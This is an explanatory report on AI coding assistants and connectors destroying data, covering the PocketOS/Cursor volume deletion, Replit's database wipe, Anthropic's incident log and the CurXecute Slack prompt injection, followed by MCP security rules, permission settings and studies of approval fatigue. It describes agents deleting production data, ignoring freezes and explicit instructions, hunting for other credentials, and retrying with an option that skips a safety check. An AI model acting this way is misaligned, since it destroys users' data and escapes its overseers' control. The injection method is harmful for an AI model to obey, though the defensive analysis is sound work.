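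Crane doesn't say whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands. A confirmation prompt showing the full command would have included the word "volumeDelete" and the volume's ID, a string of letters and digits. The programmer couldn't have told from the ID whether the volume was for testing or production, but they would have had good reason to refuse, because the job didn't call for deleting anything.

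### A token made for domain names

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses at which customers reach its services, but the token could also delete volumes. Crane writes that Railway gave no warning of this when PocketOS created the token, and that every Railway token had unlimited permissions.

Railway disputes the second point. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab lists three kinds of ordinary token, which cover a whole account, one workspace, or one project. A project token can be limited further to a single environment, such as staging. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the difference obvious and that the easiest choice gave more access than the work required.

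A token limited to staging would have stopped Cursor from deleting a production volume. But PocketOS needed its token to manage its services' domains, presumably including the live ones. The three kinds of token that Abdelwahab describes limit where a program can act but don't limit what it can do there. Even a token for a single project could apparently delete that project's volumes as well as change its domains. Crane was wrong that Railway's tokens had no limits, but right that PocketOS couldn't get one for domains alone. Railway offers finer permissions through OAuth, which it intends for outside apps that a user signs in to.

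PocketOS had also left the token where Cursor could read it. Crane later told a critic, "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer." A coding assistant in effect has the permissions of every key on the computer, whatever the user has approved in the connector settings.

Abdelwahab recommends connecting assistants through Railway's MCP server instead. The user signs in through a browser and chooses which projects the assistant can reach, and no token stays on the computer. An assistant could still misuse a permitted tool, although he says the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for one to "go rogue". The MCP server also wouldn't have stopped Cursor from using the old token at PocketOS, because Cursor sent its request straight to Railway's programming interface (API).

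### A request that took effect at once

When a person deleted a volume on Railway's website, the company waited 48 hours before removing the data, and the person could cancel the deletion during that time. Deletions sent through the API had no such delay. Railway had built that part of the API for automated jobs, such as scripts that install new versions of a program, and the API treated Cursor's request like any other with a valid token.

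Crane argues that the API should have asked for a confirmation that an assistant can't complete, such as a text message to the owner. Crane recognises that an ordinary "type DELETE to confirm" would have given little protection, because an assistant can type the word as easily as a person. Requiring the owner's confirmation would work for rare deletions, but it would also hold up automated jobs that legitimately remove old volumes at night.

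Railway instead delays permanent deletion. In sungkhum's forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a Railway employee confirmed that the company now keeps volumes for 48 hours after deletions made through the API too. Nobody has to be present when the request arrives, but someone has to notice the deletion within those 48 hours. Railway emails the owner a link to restore the volume, which makes it more likely that someone will notice in time.

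The delay can also make a pending deletion look like a failed one. In August 2026 a Railway customer, meirelon, complained in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that volumes stayed on the list after Railway reported deleting them. The volumes were still in their 48-hour waiting period, and the customer had kept repeating the command. An assistant that checked the list could make the same mistake and look for a more forceful way to delete the volumes, so the list should show which ones are awaiting deletion.

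### Backups in the same place

Railway warned in its documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Crane argues that such copies hardly count as backups, because one mistake can delete them along with the original. They can help restore a few damaged records, but not a deleted volume.

Railway also kept separate copies at another site in case of a hardware failure or natural disaster, and says it does so whether or not a customer sets up backups. Cursor's request couldn't delete those copies. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion also made PocketOS's backups look unavailable on Railway's website. Crane therefore couldn't have known that a recent copy still existed, and he rebuilt his customers' records by hand. Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well.

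### How the companies explained it

Crane blames both Cursor and Railway, but Railway more. He compares PocketOS to a driver whose airbags didn't open because the carmaker had never installed them. He thinks PocketOS did what the vendors recommend by paying for a leading model and writing explicit safety rules.

Railway's executives describe the cause differently. Cooper told Leib that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token had called an old part of the API that lacked the delay. This is accurate but makes the assistant sound like the main problem, when Railway had left the old route open and made the most powerful token the easiest to create. Abdelwahab is more open about both failings. He also points out that the API's designers assumed whoever sent a command knew why they were sending it.

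Leib had asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, and Tom's Hardware found no statement from either. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation, which advertises "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from altering or destroying production systems. He also cites earlier complaints, including one from December 2025 that Cursor acknowledged a user's instruction, "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team admitted to a critical bug in that case. Without an explanation from Cursor, it isn't clear whether its guardrails failed at PocketOS, were switched off, or didn't cover this kind of command.

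### What the confession is worth

When Crane asked the assistant why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had "violated every principle I was given". Crane presented this as a confession, and many headlines did the same.

A model answers such a question as it answers any other, by producing text that fits the conversation so far. By then the conversation contained the rules, the commands, the result and a question from an upset user, and an apology that goes through the rules one by one fits these well. The model has no separate record of what led it to write the earlier command, so it reconstructs a reason from the conversation, much as an outsider would. Live Science adds that assistants can be sycophantic, telling users what they seem to want to hear.

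Parts of the confession can be checked without relying on the assistant's word. Railway confirmed the request, and Crane knew that nobody had asked for a deletion. A session log would show whether Cursor had opened Railway's documentation first. But the claim that it "guessed" the volume belonged to staging can't be checked this way. The explanation is plausible, but the assistant would probably have written something similar if the cause had been different.

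The confession shaped the public account of the incident. Futurism warned that Crane's version relies heavily on the assistant's self-diagnosis. PC Gamer went further than the evidence and concluded that the AI knew it was breaking its guidelines and "pressed ahead anyway". A model may recognise a broken rule once someone points to the damage, but that doesn't show it took the rule into account beforehand. To find the cause, someone would have to run the same job many times and change one thing at a time, such as the wording of the rule or the presence of the token.

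Anthropic's coding assistant has an automated check that reviews actions before they take place. The check doesn't see the model's explanations for its actions, because Anthropic found that a model could produce persuasive excuses, such as that the user had "implicitly approved" a step.

### Replit and Anthropic's incident log

A similar deletion drew wide attention nine months earlier. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was testing Replit, a service whose assistant builds and runs programs for its users. Fortune (2025) reports that the assistant wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning nothing in the live system was supposed to change.

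Like PocketOS's rules, the freeze was an instruction, and the assistant evidently could still change the database. Removing its write access during the freeze would have prevented the deletion. Replit's assistant also confessed, and wrote that it had panicked when its queries returned no results. The empty results may well have played a part, but "panicked" is how a person would explain such a mistake, and a programmer can't tell from it what to fix.

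Anthropic has logged similar incidents with its own models, which suggests that these two cases weren't isolated. In one, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", meaning separate lines of work on the same code. Claude listed the branches on the shared server, picked those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. In another, Claude uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster, and in a third it tried to change the structure of a production database.

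Claude also prepared to post a script on a public GitHub page to get help with a bug, although the user might have considered the script confidential. In another case, a safety check stopped Claude from releasing a program, and Claude tried again with an option that skips the check.

Claude's search for other credentials after a login error is the closest match to the PocketOS incident. Anthropic wrote that it had documented this pattern of overeager behaviour in the system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 4.6, the model PocketOS was using. Crane had picked a capable model partly for safety, but a model that is better at getting around obstacles can also be better at finding a forgotten token.

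### Lecture notes and an inbox

Ordinary users have had similar accidents since. In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*, he came back to a message saying that Claude had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes. Claude had also found one wrong page reference but hadn't corrected it.

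NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead* reports that Baude got everything back from Dropbox, which had kept earlier versions. Neither account establishes how Claude reached the files, so it may not have used a connector. Claude could have been working in a folder on Baude's computer that Dropbox copied to the cloud, in which case deleting files there would also have deleted them from Dropbox.

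The job required changing some files and deleting none. If the software had required Baude's approval for each deletion, Claude would have had to wait until he returned from lunch to delete the syllabus. Claude did at least report the deletion and apologize without being asked. If it had mentioned only the wrong page number, Baude might not have noticed the syllabus was missing until he needed it.

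Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox* describes another case in which an assistant called OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, despite her instructions. OpenClaw is a program that people run themselves, not one of the official connectors in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Tom's Hardware also mentions an assistant that reportedly deleted the edit of a television show in October 2026, weeks before the show's release, but gives few details.

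None of these reports shows an official Gmail or Drive connector destroying someone's files. One reason may be that those connectors offer less dangerous tools. Engadget notes that Claude can move an email to the trash but can't delete it permanently. Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails* lists a similar tool for Drive, which by default requires the user's approval. A user who approves too quickly can still restore the file from the trash. Such accidents may also go unreported, because few people would post about a file they quickly restored.

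### A Slack message that started a program

In August 2025 the company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Cursor, which it called CurXecute (CVE-2025-54135). The flaw let an outsider cause at least as much damage as in the PocketOS, Lemkin and Baude cases, none of which involved an attack.

The attacker posted a message with hidden instructions in a Slack channel that Cursor could read through a connector the user had approved. When the user asked Cursor to summarise recent messages, it read the attacker's text too. Up to this point, the attack used the same indirect prompt injection as the calendar attack on Gemini. But it only needed Cursor to write one file, not to send or delete anything.

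Cursor keeps a list of its MCP servers in a configuration file. For a server on the user's own computer, the entry includes the command that starts it. A harmless entry looks roughly like this:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "lease-files": {
      "command": "start-file-server",
      "args": ["/home/ana/leases"]
    }
  }
}
```

The "command" line names a program, and "args" specifies which folder it should open. Cursor automatically started new servers on the list without checking whether the program was an MCP server, so an attacker could put any command there. The injected instructions told Cursor to add such an entry, and Cursor then ran the attacker's command with the user's permissions.

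Cursor required approval to change an existing sensitive settings file, but not to create a new one. If a project had no MCP configuration file yet, an injected instruction could therefore create one without the user's approval. Aim Security also found that Cursor saved suggested edits before the user accepted them, so a command in an edit could run even if the user then clicked "reject".

A narrower Slack permission would hardly have helped, since the attack only required reading a message. It would have been better to stop the attack before the program in the file ran. If Cursor had asked for approval before starting any new server and shown the command, the user would have seen a request to run an unfamiliar program in reply to a question about Slack. A similar approval request could have stopped the deletion at PocketOS, where there was no hostile text for a scanner to find. Cursor fixed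 the flaw before Aim Security published the details.

### When writing a file runs a program

If an assistant makes a bad edit to a lease in Google Drive, the lease is wrong until someone corrects it. But many files in a programming project contain instructions for a computer, and some run automatically. Permission to write files can therefore amount to permission to run programs, even if the assistant's settings list the two separately.

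How soon the program runs depends on the file:

- Cursor acted on a new entry in its MCP configuration immediately.
- A command in a terminal's start-up file runs the next time the programmer opens a terminal.
- Git can run a small script, called a hook, each time the programmer saves a version of the code.
- A package can include a script that runs when someone installs it.
- Code in a test file runs when the programmer, or the assistant, next tests the program.

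The programmer may have approved none of these runs, or may have approved a routine-looking command such as "run the tests". A confirmation prompt would show the command's name but not the lines the assistant had added to the test file earlier. To judge the command, the programmer would need to see what had changed since the last run.

Asking for approval of every edit isn't practical, because a coding assistant may make hundreds in a day. Anthropic lets Claude Code in auto mode edit files inside the project without running its automated check, reasoning that programmers can review the changes in git. This works well for code that someone reads before it runs, but less well for a file that another program uses immediately, since any damage could happen before anyone reviews the change.

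An assistant's maker can let it edit ordinary code freely but make it ask before changing start-up files, hooks or its own configuration. No list of such files will be complete, since every new programming tool can bring its own. A sandbox works without a list, because it confines the assistant and anything it starts to a closed-off part of the computer. A program started by a bad edit could then damage the project but couldn't read the programmer's other files.

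Without a sandbox, the program can use everything the programmer can. At PocketOS, a command injected through Slack could have read the same Railway token that Cursor found by itself. The attacker could have copied the customer records before deleting the volume, and Railway's offsite backups wouldn't have undone the theft.

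## What the protocol and the apps let a user allow or forbid

Cursor needed only a valid token to delete PocketOS's data. MCP's maintainers tightened its token rules in the revision of July 28, 2026, but there are other ways to stop a harmful action. A server can request the user's confirmation before it acts, labels on tools can help an assistant identify the risky ones, and the assistant's settings determine which calls run without approval. Of these, users can usually change only the settings.

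### What authorisation covers

MCP's authorisation rules cover how the user signs in when connecting an assistant to a server, how the assistant gets its access token, and which scopes the token includes. They don't require a check that each call matches what the user asked for. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) also makes authorisation optional. A server that gives out train times may not need it, but the protocol doesn't require it for a server with private files either.

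These rules apply to remote servers. A server on the user's own computer should instead use login keys already stored in that computer's environment. It can then do whatever those keys allow, and no consent screen shows the user what that is.

When an assistant first contacts a protected remote server, the server refuses the request and should list the scopes it requires, and the assistant should ask for only those. If a later call needs more, the server can refuse it and name the missing scope. Someone who connected a file server to read a lease might see a second consent screen when the assistant first tries to edit a lease. The new token should include both the old scopes and the new one, so permissions tend to accumulate.

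Each token must also be valid for only one server. Suppose a company's login system issues tokens for both its mail server and a unit converter. The converter receives its own token with every request. If the mail server also accepted that token, whoever ran the converter could use it to read the user's mail. The assistant therefore has to name the server it wants a token for, and every server has to reject tokens issued for another. A server also may not pass the user's token to a different service. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) notes that tying a token to one server works only if the login system supports it.

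### The new check on the login service

After a user signs in, the login service sends a code back through the browser, and the assistant exchanges it for a token. In a mix-up attack, an attacker who runs one login service tries to obtain a code that an honest service issued.

For example, a user starts connecting an assistant to a malicious server, and the attacker's login service redirects the browser to the sign-in page of the user's cloud drive. The user signs in, and the drive's login service returns a genuine code. But the assistant still has the attacker's login service on record for this connection, so it sends the code there. The attacker may then be able to exchange the code for access to the drive.

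Under the revision, before the assistant opens the browser, it records which login service, or issuer, it expects a reply from. It then compares the issuer named in the reply with the one on record, and if they differ, it must not send the code anywhere. In its May announcement of the revision, Model Context Protocol (2026) describes this kind of attack as more common with MCP because one assistant connects to many servers.

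The check works only if the honest service includes its name in its reply, which the revision recommends but doesn't require. If the name is missing, the assistant may proceed without the check. The maintainers expect to require the name in a future revision.

Neither the check nor the one-server rule helps once an attacker has hijacked the assistant through an injected instruction, because the assistant already holds the right token for each server.

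### A server that asks before it acts

A service often has information that the assistant lacks, such as how many files a deletion would remove or whether customers are using a database. Servers could already question the user during a call, but they had to keep a connection open while they waited, which was awkward for services that spread requests over many machines. Supabase, which hosts databases, had postponed adding such questions for that reason. In the Model Context Protocol's announcement of the change, Supabase's head of product, Inian Parameshwaran, welcomed it because the company's tools can now ask before creating a paid project or running a query that would delete data.

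Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) sets out the new procedure. When the assistant calls a tool that deletes files, the server can return a question instead of deleting anything. The main part of its reply looks roughly like this:

```json
{
  "resultType": "input_required",
  "inputRequests": {
    "confirm": {
      "method": "elicitation/create",
      "params": {
        "mode": "form",
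        "message": "Delete 3 files?",
        "requestedSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": { "confirmed": { "type": "boolean" } },
          "required": ["confirmed"]
        }
      }
    }
  },
  "requestState": "(the server's notes on the task)"
}
```

The assistant's software shows the question to the user, then repeats the original call with the answer attached. It also returns the "requestState" text unchanged, so any of the company's machines can continue the task.

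Because this text passes through the assistant's software, someone could tamper with it. In an example from the May announcement, it is just an encoded list of three files. If a server trusted such a list, an attacker could swap in other files after the user approved the deletion. Servers must protect the text so that they can detect any change that could affect permissions or what the server does. They should also tie the text to one user and make it expire.

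Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) requires the assistant to show which server is asking for information and to let the user decline. Closing the window counts as cancelling, not as approval. Servers may not use forms to ask for passwords, and they may ask the user questions only while handling a request.

A confirmation like this is of little use if its wording is vague, as in "Delete 3 files?", which doesn't identify the files. The server can ask only if the assistant supports such questions. Otherwise, the server has to refuse the call or go ahead without asking. A malicious server won't ask at all. Even when an answer arrives, the server can't be sure that a person gave it, because the assistant may collect answers "from the user or other sources".

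A server can get a more reliable answer by sending the user to a page on its own website. MCP provides this option for things like passwords and payments, but a hosting company such as Railway could also use it to have the owner confirm before a database is deleted. Crane wanted a confirmation that the assistant can't complete by itself, and this would come close, unless the assistant also controls the user's browser.

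### Four labels and their defaults

Before any of this happens, the assistant has to decide whether to make the call at all. A server can help by attaching annotations to its tools. Model Context Protocol defines four that describe a tool's behaviour:

| Annotation | What "true" means | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | False |
| Destructive | The tool can delete or overwrite things, not just add them | True |
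| Idempotent | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False |
| Open-world | The tool deals with outside people or systems | True |

An assistant that follows the defaults treats an unlabelled tool as one that could do damage. The label "idempotent" means that repeating an action has no further effect, which helps an assistant decide whether to try again after a network error. Moving a lease to the trash twice has the same result as doing it once, but emailing it to Ana twice gives her two copies.

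Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how an assistant could use a label it couldn't trust. The maintainers compromised by treating every annotation as a hint that informs a decision but doesn't enforce it. A dishonest server can label a tool read-only and use it to delete the user's files. If the assistant skips the confirmation prompt for read-only tools, the user won't get a chance to object.

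If a server wrongly labels a safe tool as destructive, the user only sees an unnecessary prompt. An assistant can therefore act on an untrusted server's warning that a tool is destructive, but shouldn't rely on its claim that a tool is safe. When a guarantee is needed, the maintainers recommend controls outside the label, such as access permissions or a sandbox. For example, if an access token has only Google's `drive.readonly` scope, Google will refuse to delete a file with it, however the server has labelled the tool.

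Many servers have no annotations, and assistants differ in how strictly they apply the defaults. Nearly a year after introducing annotations, the maintainers knew of no assistant that displayed them in its approval prompts or let users filter tools by them. The nearest equivalent they found was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17 percent of users had turned on.

Even an accurate "read-only" label can give a false sense of safety. Search terms can carry private data to whoever runs the search tool, as Rehberger's test of deep research showed. PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications* adds that a tool for reading email may download attachments, which can contain malware.

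### Settings in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

The assistant's own settings are more dependable than labels because its software can refuse to pass on a call, whatever the model has written.

A user can set a connector's tools in Claude to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", either individually or by group, such as all the tools that write or delete. Blocking that group makes the connector read-only within Claude, although the token may still permit changes. Hartherz points out in *Claude*, a short setup guide, that the user first has to sign in with full permissions, and warns that Auto mode can run tools marked "Needs approval" without asking. Anyone who never wants Claude to delete a file should therefore choose "Blocked".

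ChatGPT's settings are based on the kind of action. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes up to four levels, depending on the account and the app:

- "Always ask" requires approval even for reading.
- "Allow read actions" requires approval only for changes.
- "Allow low-risk actions" approves low-risk actions automatically, while riskier ones may lead to a prompt or a refusal.
- "Allow all actions" removes the additional prompts.

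The last level isn't available as the default for a whole account, but users may be able to choose it for a single app. They can also set different levels for two accounts with the same service, such as an old Gmail account and the one they use every day. If a user chooses a stricter level, OpenAI still has access to the connected account until the user disconnects it.

Gemini's choice is broader, since a personal user connects Workspace as a whole or not at all.

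Company administrators have more control than individual subscribers:

| Assistant | What an individual can set | What a company administrator can set |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | An approval level, for the account or for one connected app | Approval levels for the workspace, which actions many apps offer, and whether new ones start enabled |
| Claude | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each tool | The same three settings for everyone, which members can't override |
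| Gemini | Whether Workspace is connected | Whether Gemini can search a given Workspace service |

On Claude's Enterprise plan, administrators can also limit connectors by role. If a member's role requires approval for a tool that the organisation always allows, Anthropic applies the stricter setting. ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu plans also let administrators decide which roles can use an app. OpenAI leaves the newer combined actions for Drive, Docs, Sheets and Slides off by default on those two plans but turns them on for its Business plan. Even if an administrator blocks an app's direct actions, ChatGPT may still be able to retrieve the same content from a synced index.

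ChatGPT administrators can enable all actions that a publisher adds later, only those that read data, or none. The help page for individuals doesn't mention this choice, but the approval levels should still give some protection. If someone has chosen "Allow read actions" and Drive's connector gains a tool for deleting files, ChatGPT should ask before using it. Anthropic's guide doesn't specify whether blocking a group of tools in Claude also blocks tools added to the group later, so the list is worth checking from time to time.

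ChatGPT also has a Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI introduced in February 2026 for people at particular risk of attack. It disables some features and limits web browsing to stored copies of pages, so that ChatGPT doesn't send live requests to outside sites. It adds to the app permissions, which determine when ChatGPT asks for approval but don't block those requests or disable those features.

### Settings for five Drive tools

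Suppose someone uses Claude to find household documents in Drive and occasionally share one. An honest developer might label five of the tools as follows, and the user could choose these settings:

| Tool | Annotation | Sensible setting | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Read-only, open-world | Always allow | The results include a stranger's shared file with hidden instructions |
| Read | Read-only, open-world | Always allow, or Needs approval if the Drive holds confidential files | Private text enters the conversation, and another tool sends it out |
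| Create | Not read-only, not destructive | Needs approval | Claude puts private details in a folder that other people can open |
| Share | Destructive, open-world | Needs approval | The user approves the wrong Ana |
| Delete | Destructive, idempotent | Blocked | Claude overwrites the lease with a different tool |

Sharing is the hardest of these to label. It gives someone access without removing anything, so under MCP's definition a developer could reasonably call it non-destructive. But the user can't undo it once Ana has downloaded the file. OpenAI says developers should mark irreversible actions as destructive, which is the safer rule here.

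Search and read tools have the mildest labels, but hidden instructions reach the model through them. Approving every search would be tedious, so it makes more sense to restrict the tools that can do damage afterwards. Blocking deletion is a minor inconvenience, since users can delete files in Drive themselves. But each setting applies to only one tool, so if Claude can send email without approval, requiring approval to share files in Drive won't keep the lease private.

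### What the NSA asks for

In May, shortly before the revision, the US National Security Agency published *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), which warns that MCP has spread faster than its security has developed. The agency found that many implementations have no authentication, and that those with it often don't distinguish permission to read from permission to delete. It also criticises approval procedures that let a server the user already trusts gain new abilities without asking again.

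The guidance is for organisations, and much of it applies long-standing security practice to AI tools. The NSA asks them to:

- choose servers that someone still maintains, and review their code;
- keep tools that handle public data apart from those that handle sensitive data;
- run each tool in a sandbox with only the access it needs;
- check the inputs of every call and treat every tool's output as untrusted;
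- sign messages and make them expire, so that an attacker can't alter or reuse them;
- filter outgoing traffic and log every call;
- scan their networks for MCP servers that nobody approved.

An individual can follow some of this advice, such as avoiding abandoned servers and limiting what each one can reach. The NSA also recommends a local server for private data. This makes sense for files that exist only on the user's computer, but it adds little privacy for a lease that Google already stores. A local server isn't necessarily safer, since postmark-mcp was a package that users installed themselves.

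The July revision dealt with only part of this list. It strengthened the sign-in process, but authorisation is still optional, and sandboxing and filtering are still up to the companies that run the servers and assistants.

### Whether the revision weakens control

Some critics think the revision gives those companies even more to do. Previously, an assistant and a server could open a session, and the server recognised later requests by a session ID that the model never saw. The revision removes these sessions, so every request has to be complete in itself. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) argues that this moves enforcement from the protocol to the assistant and its developers. Akamai, a security and networking company, agrees that developers now carry more responsibility, but credits the revision with ending session hijacking and unsolicited prompts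 from servers.

Developers have new work, but the old sessions never included a check on whether a user wanted a file deleted. According to MCP's own documentation, quoted in NSA guidance written before the revision, the protocol can't enforce its security principles. The revision makes one kind of enforcement easier, because each request to a remote server must now show the tool's name in its header. A company can therefore block "delete_file" at its network gateway without reading the rest of the message. Servers must reject a request if its header and contents don't match. People at home have no such gateway and depend on the assistant's settings.

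Instead of using a session ID, a server that needs to remember something between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, can give the model an identifier to pass back later. Backslash Security warns that this identifier is now visible in the conversation and that anyone who has it can gain access. Kale describes how an instruction hidden in a support ticket could make the model reveal the identifier. The maintainers consider the visibility an advantage, because the model can carry an identifier from one tool to another.

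The danger from a stolen identifier depends on whether the server has a sign-in. If the server uses MCP's authorisation, the assistant's software attaches an access token to every request, outside the conversation. The server can then check that the basket belongs to the user with that token and reject anyone else. Kale recommends validating identifiers on every request. A server without a sign-in can't link the basket to a user this way, so anyone who has the identifier may be able to use the basket.

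Servers can also display small interactive pages inside the assistant, a feature called MCP Apps. Kale warns that an attacker could plant a malicious script in such a page. The maintainers respond that the assistant runs each page in a sandbox and that anything the page tries to do goes through the same consent process as an ordinary tool call. This limits what a script can do, but Akamai also warns of phishing. A sandbox wouldn't necessarily stop a page from imitating one of the assistant's own prompts and asking for a password.

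### A work account linked to a personal Claude account

A user can also approve the right connector and scopes but give access to the wrong Claude account. Bold Security's *Account Confusion Risk in Claude Connectors Allows Corporate Data Exfiltration* gives the example of an employee whose company has approved Claude's Slack connector. The employee adds the connector while signed in to a personal Claude account and approves Claude's access at Slack's prompt. The personal account can then read the company's Slack.

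The consent screen looks the same for both accounts. Anthropic's servers handle the sign-in for every Claude user and use a single ID with Slack. Slack can identify the Slack user who agreed, but not the Claude account that will receive the access. MCP's new issuer check wouldn't help, because the authorization code comes from the right login service.

Chats that draw on the company's messages are then stored in the personal account, outside the company's rules on training and retention, and the employee keeps them after leaving the job. Bold Security considers the mistake most likely when someone has work and personal browser windows open side by side, but it reports no actual cases. An employee could also do it on purpose.

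Anthropic's *Restrict verified-domain connectors to your Enterprise* describes a setting that stops Claude accounts outside a company from using the company's work email addresses to connect to 21 services, including Slack, Gmail and Google Drive. Anthropic can do this because it knows which Claude account is signed in and can often learn from the service which work account the user is connecting. Bold Security, which sells software that monitors employees' devices, overlooks this when it concludes that only the device can reveal which account is in use.

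Only companies on the Enterprise plan can turn the setting on. It doesn't cut off existing connections or alert an administrator when it blocks a new one. If a service doesn't share the user's identity, Claude allows the connection. Anthropic describes the setting as protection against accidents, not deliberate theft. OpenAI offers companies a similar restriction for some ChatGPT apps if they ask its support team, which also leaves existing connections in place.

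A simpler safeguard would also protect people on other plans. Before sending the user to Slack, Claude could display the email address of the Claude account about to receive access. For now, users have to check which account they are signed in to. Someone who notices the mistake later should disconnect Slack and delete any chats that used it.

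## Confirmation prompts and automated approval

A confirmation prompt could have prevented the deletion at PocketOS or the launch of the program through Slack, but only if the user had read it and refused. In a 2026 Anthropic test, most people approved a dangerous command. The company has since used a classifier for most approvals, a separate AI model that reviews an assistant's actions before they run.

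### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom the company paid through a research vendor. They approved or refused commands while working on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for.

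Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, blocked the command. In auto mode, the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked 6 that it allowed. The other figures follow from these:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
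| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the classifier and the tester to approve every command would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the classifier alone, and raised the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. Letting the testers overrule the classifier would have been much worse. If they had answered as they did in the study, they would have stopped only 137 of the 937 commands it flagged, though a warning might have made them more careful.

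The testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This decline is known as approval fatigue. After dozens of harmless requests, people expect the next one to be harmless too and stop reading. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who approved everything quickly may have been more likely to reach the fiftieth prompt. Testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue explains only part of the problem.

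The testers weren't risking their own projects or files, which may have made them careless, though knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made them more careful. Anthropic's article doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was or whether the selection favoured the classifier. The company also sells Claude Code, the coding assistant in question, and promotes auto mode as a way to get more work out of it. Programmers protecting their own data might well do better than 13.6 percent, but they would have to do far better to match the classifier on commands like these.

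### Prompts that people can understand

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of this overreach.

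The prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. Participants also had only 18 prompts to answer, and the overreach was frequent enough to keep them alert. Some of the overreach was mild, such as an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of 34 people allowed. The result isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's, but it suggests people can do much better than 13.6 percent when they understand what they are approving.

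In a second group, a model approved routine actions itself and referred ten to the participants, including all seven cases of overreach. Participants blocked only 53.9 percent of the overreach cases, so even a model that catches every problem offers limited protection if a person can then approve the action. Reducing the number of prompts from 18 to 10 didn't make people more careful.

A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant then asked permission for an action that overreached, they approved it two-thirds of the time. Overall, this group blocked only about 40 percent of the overreach. The "never" rules stopped all 31 actions they covered, but participants had set only 16 such rules.

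Programmers often face prompts that are harder to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of coding assistants mishandling files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 of the 105, actions ran without individual approval, often because the user had turned off prompts. In 31 of the 105, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

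### What people approve at work

Anthropic says Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, up from the 93 percent it reported in March. This figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of requests if one in a thousand were dangerous.

There is better evidence that many users are tired of prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off. By June 2026, about half the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python program to run, which is nearly the same as allowing everything.

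Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7 percent believed they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they had become less careful over time, and 76.6 percent said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Anthropic's experiment gives reason to doubt these self-assessments. One interviewee said that careful review defeated the purpose of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

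Claude Code can also present a plan for the whole job before it starts, and users reject 39 percent of these plans. Users may look at a plan more carefully because it describes the work in terms they can compare with their request. Someone who wants a lease sent to Ana can easily see that a plan to share the whole folder goes too far. Rejecting a plan is also less disruptive than refusing a command, which interrupts a job that may be nearly finished.

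But the 39 percent doesn't measure how well people catch dangerous plans, because rejecting a plan is also the normal way to ask for a better design. Many of the rejected plans may have been safe. A plan also can't cover problems that appear later. At PocketOS, Cursor deleted the volume only after it ran into a login problem, so a plan approved at the start would probably not have mentioned deletion.

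*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) recommends that assistants confirm the goal and scope first, then let low-risk actions proceed and ask about risky ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) supports this with a model of reviewer fatigue in which asking about every action can be less safe than asking less often. But the model isn't a study of real people, and Yan's participants did no better with fewer prompts. Assistants probably need to ask clearer questions as well as fewer.

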